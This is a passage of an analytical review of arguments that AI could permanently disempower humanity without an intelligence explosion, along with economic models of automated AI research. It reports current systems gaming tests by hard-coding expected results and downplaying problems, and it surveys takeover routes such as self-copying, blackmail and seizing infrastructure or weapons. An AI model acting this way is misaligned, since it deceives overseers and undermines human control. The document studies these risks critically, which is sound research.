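Thorstad's demand for evidence of accelerating growth applies only to arguments that depend on such growth. Several researchers think AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity even if it improves gradually. Most of them expect people to put large numbers of AI systems to work and later find that they can no longer control them, rather than a single system to escape from a laboratory.

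### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the most detailed argument of this kind. Carlsmith separates five ideas about takeoff that people often conflate: AI might improve quickly, improve faster than past trends suggest, put one group far ahead of the rest, improve through feedback loops, or include a single system that improves itself. Some of these could happen without the others. For example, progress could be very fast while several companies remain equally advanced. Carlsmith thinks all five could affect the danger, but his argument does not assume any of them.

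The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

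| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
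| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and warns that long chains of premises can mislead, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and each extra premise therefore tends to lower the total. His estimate could also be too high, because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

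His first number is a forecast of AI progress. The second is below 100% because collections of specialized tools might do most of the work without any system that plans and understands power. Both premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies already compete to sell AI agents. If both are certain and the other numbers stay the same, the total is about 10%.

The third premise plays the role in Carlsmith's argument that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses played in Bostrom's. Developers select systems that behave well in tests, without directly choosing or fully understanding their objectives, so a system that would seek power only in situations the tests never covered will pass. Carlsmith still gave this premise a probability of only 40%, because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, and training hard against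 visible power-seeking might be enough for that.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely try to score well in ways their developers did not intend, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems. So training does produce unintended aims. But this is weaker evidence for the power-seeking that Carlsmith's premise describes, because a system can cheat on a test without wanting any lasting influence.

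Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might use an AI system they had reason to distrust. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than humans, who work in a laboratory for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, win elections for their clients and plan military campaigns, but they don't care about being helpful and would take power if it got them more food. When the next pandemic came, many people would want to use them anyway, and anyone who refused would fall behind competitors who used them. Each use would give the chimpanzees a little more influence outside the laboratory.

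The speed of takeoff affects the fourth and fifth premises. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith warns against assuming, especially in a slow takeoff, that failures on the smaller scale would grow into the larger one. His total averages over fast and slow takeoffs, so it does not measure the risk if growth is gradual. A reader who is sure that growth will be gradual should lower the probabilities of both premises. Halving them would cut his original 5% estimate to a little over 1%.

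### Many systems with ordinary powers

Carlsmith's argument requires only that humans end up without power, whoever has it instead, whereas Bostrom's required a singleton. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human or institution rules the world.

He lists more familiar ways of gaining influence than Bostrom's superpowers. A system might hack into computers and run copies of itself on them. It might earn or steal money and use it to buy computing power. It could get people to do things for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. It might take over automated factories, electrical grids or weapons. Many copies of one system might also coordinate better than any human organization.

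Carlsmith stresses the limits on all of these. An AI hacker has to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems will have strengthened. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, and new technology often requires slow experiments. A system that outperforms every individual human may still be weaker than a large organization with good AI of its own.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, add two ways AI systems could gain power without any of them being exceptionally intelligent. First, software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AI systems could grow very large, and together they might have a lot of power. Second, people might give them power. For example, if an army lets AI control its drones, the AI doesn't need to hack them.

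Both routes work best if the systems act on the same side, but thousands of AI systems with different owners and goals could just as easily obstruct one another. Carlsmith answers that if nobody has found a practical way to prevent unintended power-seeking, almost all of the most capable systems could be prone to it at once. Humans would then have few trustworthy systems to defend them, even if the power-seeking ones never formed an alliance. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on alignment failing nearly everywhere, whereas Bostrom's version requires only one failure, in the leading project.

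### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one that grows by 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. The research project AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore follow the usual historical pattern, in which growth speeds up in stages, but the stages would be far shorter than ever before. By Bostrom's definitions, it would probably count as moderate.

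Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one. An AI system slightly less capable than the one that doubles output in a year should still be able to raise growth to about 50%, and he expects the weaker system to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before the stronger one. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, in his sense, at about 30%.

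*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the definition. AI could develop gradually and have little effect on total output until it was nearly powerful enough to transform the world. Suppose AI makes up 0.2% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After two years, total output is only 26% higher, but in the third year it more than doubles. Output did not come close to doubling over the four years before that, so this counts as a fast takeoff, although AI's own growth rate never changed. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the economy might grow by 5% a year until the day a superintelligence kills everyone, in which case output figures would give no warning.

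So the definition depends more on how widely people use AI than on how quickly AI improves. It therefore suits Christiano's own worry about a world that comes to rely on AI before losing control.

### A whimper and a bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes this loss of control in two parts. The first comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick result to measure. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so it will help people more with goals that are easy to measure.

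At first this is a nuisance that people can fix. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might suppress reports, and the government could respond with a better measure. But as institutions become more complicated, people need AI to find and correct such problems, and that AI is also working towards something measurable. Investors get richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them. A country that slows down falls behind the others. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

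His second part is closer to Carlsmith's argument. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes will score well, because good performance is how it gets more influence. Such systems might be useful for years. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The bang comes when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off some failures, those cause others, and systems that had cooperated no longer have a reason to. Humans could also lose control quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and found that no system obeyed it.

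Carl Shulman objected in a comment that robot armies are part of the essay's scenario too. Some readers took the essay to mean only that humans would become irrelevant, but if AI systems take power from humans and keep it when humans object, they must by then have military force that humans can't overcome. Shulman is right, so the scenario is more violent and harder to bring about than the essay's gentle tone suggests.

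The whimper scenario also might not be an existential catastrophe on its own, because such a catastrophe has to be permanent and a society that measures the wrong things can normally change its mind. Several people who discuss these scenarios think the problem would become permanent mainly through AI systems that seek power and resist correction. If so, the whimper is mainly a way of becoming vulnerable to those systems rather than a separate catastrophe.

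On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is an estimate of the average loss of humanity's potential, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's probability.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control even without AI systems plotting anything. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They argue that nobody notices how much this need protects people because it has always existed.

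In this scenario, competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI systems that run day and night, are easy to copy and do not incur payroll taxes. Companies that insist on close human supervision are slower and lose business. Workers see little point in training for jobs that AI will soon do, so they become easier to replace. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to pass laws that would protect human workers.

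Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less influence over an economy that mostly serves AI. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody went hungry, since humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future.

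Unlike the catastrophe Bostrom describes, this one could happen even if every AI system did just what its owner asked and none had a strange goal or a secret plan. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument's weak point is the step from humans losing work to humans losing control. Humans would start with all the votes and nearly all the property. A pensioner who lives on dividends has no labour to withdraw but still decides how to spend the money, and a parliament could tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments have seized property and revoked rights before, and that those regimes still depended on people and could collapse if they didn't meet people's basic needs.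 With enough AI, that last safeguard would disappear. This is a good reason to think human control would become less secure, but it doesn't show that democracies would fail without the safeguard, or that several very different countries would all fail in the same way.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

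In the decisive version, a single chain of events leads to catastrophe. One system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and its influence spreads through global networks because resistance is too weak to stop it. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each cause trouble in their own area, and these troubles reinforce one another. For instance, false information makes people distrust their government, the government responds with surveillance, and surveillance deepens the distrust. With every round, society gets worse at repairing the damage, until an ordinary shock is enough to bring it down.

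Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer trust anyone enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

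Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because the world economy recovered. Survivors of her scenario would still have libraries and farmland, and no hostile superintelligence would stop them from rebuilding. The accumulative hypothesis is a convincing account of how AI could contribute to a terrible disaster, but she hasn't shown that the disaster would be existential.

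*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as a single pathway, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford the basics. This blurs an important difference, because Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while relative disempowerment could happen in a booming economy, with little to alarm anyone.

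The difference also affects how well each account stands up to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes both for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is serious for Kasirzadeh's account, because blackouts, market crashes and wars would also hit data centres and chip factories, which might slow down the technology causing the disruption. It is less serious for Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which the process makes AI companies richer as it continues.

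### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but says their proponents must explain three things that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not have to: how AI would gain control when rivals and humans have time to react, why modest powers would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and why anyone needs to act now.

AI systems could gain control without any single system winning, as Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees shows. It is harder to explain why people would not use the extra time to fix the problem. Carlsmith points to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and emissions are still a problem. Warning signs from AI might also stop appearing, because more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people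 will catch. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

But people do sometimes hold back. Carlsmith himself mentions human cloning, the slower-than-expected spread of nuclear weapons, and the countries that cut back nuclear power after accidents. These examples show that a slow takeoff would give humanity a real chance to prevent catastrophe. Humanity could waste that chance, so the arguments establish that catastrophe is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely.

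Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't show in enough detail how the ordinary powers on his list would together cause a catastrophe. He notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. An AI system that crashed markets or misfired missiles would do far less damage than that.

The best reply is that a bomb does nothing after it explodes, so the survivors can rebuild. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with intelligent agents that would keep working against the people trying to stop them. Taking control can also require much less destruction than killing everyone. If the army goes along with it, a military coup may change who rules a country while causing few deaths.

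Whether this reply succeeds depends on how far automation has gone. If the world has already automated its armies, police and factories, AI systems would not need extraordinary abilities, because people would have given them the means of control. But if humans still do most of the physical work, AI systems might depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs, and a strike could then defeat the systems. Neither Carlsmith nor Christiano shows in detail how the world would come to automate its armies, police and factories without stopping partway.

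Thorstad argues for leaving a distant danger to later generations, partly because AI might change a lot by then. He notes that safety work on the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be of little use for modern machine learning.

This is the easiest of the three hurdles to clear, because a takeoff that lasts ten years could still begin soon. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. The behaviour that Redwood Research describes also gives researchers something relevant to study today, though a very different kind of AI could make their results obsolete. Gradual disempowerment is another reason to act early, because people will find it easier to keep their economic and political influence than to regain it after losing most of it.

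### What is left of the original conclusion

AI systems with the wrong goals could permanently take power from humanity even without rapid growth in their intelligence. The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses support this possibility just as well without such growth, and Carlsmith shows how to base the rest of the argument on systems that people would have strong reasons to use.

Bostrom's stronger claim, that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, is harder to support without an intelligence explosion. It relied largely on the assumptions that the world would have no time to respond and that nobody could resist the winner. If growth is gradual, a surprise takeover by one system and sudden extinction are both much less likely. Catastrophe would usually require companies, voters and governments to keep failing over a long period, and any of them might do better than the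 pessimists expect. Christiano argues for a slow takeoff but still calls a fast one a key risk factor. With a fast enough takeoff, he expects the same problems to arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

These scenarios also call for different remedies. Bostrom thought nearly everything depended on getting the first superintelligence's goals right beforehand. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risks, a network of regulators who monitor particular sectors and share their findings. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even perfectly obedient AI would leave the political problem of keeping institutions working for people they no longer need.

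## Whether automated AI research would outrun diminishing returns

Thorstad and his opponents agree that ideas in AI get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI researchers would multiply fast enough to compensate. In current growth models, the answer depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Fully automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

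### The condition for acceleration

In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of AI software efficiency, A, is proportional to R^λ A^(−β). Here R is the amount of research, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

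Economists can estimate r while people still do the research. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, because otherwise the rate would change. Then r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency quadruples every year while research effort doubles, r is 2.

The table compares different values of r. Its times are multiples of the first doubling time, and it assumes λ = 1, which means that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

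| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, because a fixed set of computers can do only so many calculations. As software approaches the best possible use of them, r must fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Nobody knows how far away that point is. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubt that it lies just above the human level. They expect that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will take far more computing power than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave much room for greater efficiency. In Forethought's *How quick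 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume, as an input to their model, that software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Ten doublings would use up only about three of those factors.

The sharp divide at r = 1 also results partly from the form of the equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University gives the example of dA/dt = A log A, under which A eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. Nobody has enough data to distinguish such a curve from one with r slightly above 1.

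The starting speed may matter as much to the risk of catastrophe as whether r is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take a little over two years at r = 1.2 and about nine years at r = 0.8. But if the first doubling takes one month, the same gain takes only about two years even at r = 0.8. Progress would slow throughout those two years but still be far faster than anything governments are used to.

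### How Eth and Davidson estimate r

Eth and Davidson looked for fields with measurements of how quickly both software efficiency and research effort had grown. The most useful was image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers to measure effort, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

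Its central estimates for other fields varied more: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm had become 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advised readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

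Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments. They thought r might double if they included what developers do to a model after its main training, such as giving it better tools, because studies of efficiency leave out much of this work. It might double again if they counted new abilities as well as more efficient versions of old ones. These two changes gave a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power was growing throughout the period studied, which may explain some of the measured progress. For research on fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson therefore reduced the guess to between about 0.5 and 2.

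The adjustments are judgements, and each is larger than the difference between a slowdown and an explosion. The final range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it favours neither outcome. Eth and Davidson still concluded that an explosion from software alone was fairly likely if nobody prevented it. The estimates are a partial answer to Thorstad because they show that diminishing returns, which he and Bloom and colleagues documented in many fields, need not stop growth in this one, but they don't show that growth would accelerate.

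Eth and Davidson also distinguish the acceleration from an initial jump in speed. When AI takes over all AI research, a company's research workforce suddenly becomes much larger, whatever the value of r. They guess that this could cut the time software efficiency takes to double from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then become about 30 times as efficient in less than a year before progress slowed to a more familiar pace.

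### A year's progress in five weeks

The most prominent forecast of this kind comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that, about a year and a half after full automation, AI could be advancing as much every five weeks as it now does in a year.

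They took r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill compared gains in efficiency with the number of published papers in computer vision, learning by trial and error, and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Nine doublings take

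4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and a tenth of a year is about five weeks. The same equation reaches infinity only two months later, so nobody should take the end of the curve literally.

Chan and colleagues stress that their calculation is conditional: the 17 months begin when AI does all the research, and the figure assumes that r stays constant and that neither computing power nor data runs short. But they leave out the jump at the start, because their first doubling happens at today's pace. Elsewhere they estimate that this jump could be huge. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI systems in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a limit of one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

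That workforce exists only if systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson give the example of a system that needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

The λ of 1.40 is the weakest number in the forecast. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's equation allows at most twice as fast, and duplicated work should make the gain smaller. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope their ratio is still roughly right.

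But a correct ratio would not justify the five-week figure, because how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r of 1.39 and λ = 1, progress takes 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast, and by then software has to be almost 4,000 times as efficient instead of less than 400 times. With λ = 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated work, it takes nearly four years and a 15-million-fold gain in efficiency. Hardware limits might well end the process before that.

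The estimates of r are also much less certain than the range from 1.2 to 1.9 suggests, since that range covers only the central estimates. For language models, the most relevant field, the 90% interval is about 1.1 to 3.2, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extend below the threshold, to about 0.7 and 0.4.

### Experiments that need scarce computing power

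An AI researcher with a new idea for training a model usually has to test it on computers. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill show in an appendix how much this could matter. They use a standard formula in which research effort is proportional to

K^ε L^(1−ε)

where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or artificial, and ε is the share of research spending that goes on computing. They estimate this share at about two thirds. Doubling the researchers without adding computers then raises research effort by only 26%. An explosion now requires (1 − ε)r to exceed 1, which means that r itself has to exceed 3. None of their central estimates comes close.

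Even this formula may be too generous, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input caps what adding more of the other can achieve.

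The baseline estimate was 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computers can replace some of researchers' work. In this case, an explosion depends only on whether r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments almost as large as the newest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries because the models kept growing, yet companies kept paying for these experiments. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case,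 human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The pessimistic estimate also relies on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so for every year they set it at a third of the computing the company used to train its models. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant for a decade, but such a large disagreement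 about a single year gives little reason to trust that it had.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that if a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. If each doubling of software efficiency halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher or an experiment, the same hardware supports twice as many of each. Research effort then doubles no matter how poorly one input substitutes for the other, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

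This reply fails if useful experiments need more computing power as models become more powerful. A company that uses every efficiency gain to train a more powerful model could then run no more experiments than before on the same hardware. The reply therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

There is some evidence that small experiments can show how larger models will behave. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known design will behave at a larger scale is probably easier than finding out which of many new designs will still work there. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments would not remove the ceiling on progress. If researchers can use experiments a thousand times smaller, they can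 run a thousand times as many, but they gain this only once. To keep accelerating, they would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Eth and Davidson suggest other ways around the shortage. AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better software tools around a model. These are good reasons to expect a company to get more out of its computers, but it is hard to say how much more.

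Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that newer algorithms bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, automated researchers with fixed hardware would soon run out of useful algorithms to find. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected ever larger computers and looked for algorithms that would suit them. Researchers who knew they would get no more hardware might look for other kinds of algorithms.

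A ceiling on the speed of software progress could also be high enough to allow most of an intelligence explosion. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines one common formula for the bottleneck. With one set of values, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This rules out runaway growth, but a year of progress would still take only about 12 days. He also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it knew of no good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

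Scarce computing power is the most serious obstacle, because it could prevent an explosion driven by software alone even if r is well above 1. It would be less of a barrier if companies kept buying computers, as they surely would if their software were improving this fast. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so growth that relied on them would be much slower than growth from software.

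### Training runs that take months

Training one of the most advanced models can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI takes that long to train, then by Ord's argument about generation time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large r is.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If software made training 30 times as efficient, it could train a model ten times as demanding in a third of the time, so a two-month run would take about three weeks. Developers could also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

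Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs don't go into making the model more capable. Runs can also be shortened only so far, because some calculations have to happen one after another. But progress could be extremely fast even if the time between generations stopped shrinking at one month. If each generation was twice as efficient as the last, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. Training time is therefore a strong argument against infinite growth but a fairly weak one against a dangerous burst of progress. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much it would slow progress.

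### Tasks that resist automation

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all AI research. Until it does, the remaining human work could be a bottleneck that slows overall progress, as Thorstad argued.

Karthik Tadepalli models this stage in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects to the usual equation because it treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and able to do a larger share of all research tasks.

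To outrun diminishing returns, AI must become both more efficient and able to do more tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do come to limit the whole process. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, a company has to spread the same computers over more work. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single return r with separate returns for efficiency and capability, and shows that both must be above 1.

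Research can therefore accelerate indefinitely even if AI never does all of it, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough. If one task can replace another only as poorly as Tadepalli assumes, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the limit on total research almost sixfold. The single slow step in Thorstad's argument prevents an explosion only if it stays the same size.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and those for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In his simulations, an intelligence explosion happens 49% of the time, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. This suggests that diminishing returns are a bigger obstacle than tasks that resist automation.

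The capability figure is based on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete and on an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. The figure could be far too high if the hardest parts of research are hard for some reason other than length, such as choosing a good question. The 49% is also not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so the real chance of an explosion from software alone should be lower than the model gives.

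Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Raising a model's score by one point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability requires software about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort if returns to research are about 1. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. They calculated a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025 from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and they think the survey overstated it. On these figures no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

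AI may also speed up some parts of its own development but not others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this sort, in which progress accelerates until the part AI can't improve uses most of the computing power.

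They also think that AI is more likely to speed up only easily checked work in the near future, such as mathematics, programming and improving algorithms, than to speed up all economically valuable work. In biology, for example, AI may still have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. This gives more reason to doubt that Bostrom's superpowers would all improve together.

### Why r is so uncertain, and what would narrow the range

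Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique used in language models that came largely from work on computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves out that work. Whether this makes the estimate of r too high or too low depends on whether effort grew faster or slower in the omitted field than in the one counted.

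Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, its computing budget had grown about 3.7-fold, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training roughly threefold. Weighting computing at two thirds and staff at one third, as before, gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation for leading companies and got 1. Both figures are lower than the estimates from counting papers and almost exactly at the threshold. But these companies also learn from research done elsewhere, and if that research has grown more slowly than their own, the true r is higher.

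Measurements of efficiency are no better. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual progress ranging from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for everything developers do to a model. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.4 and the highest an r of 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and happens 85% of the time when in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together would.

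Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Running efficiency may be improving faster, but nobody knows whether research on it yields similar returns to research on training efficiency. The published estimates are less independent than their number suggests because some researchers worked on more than one. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill worked on three of the other studies.

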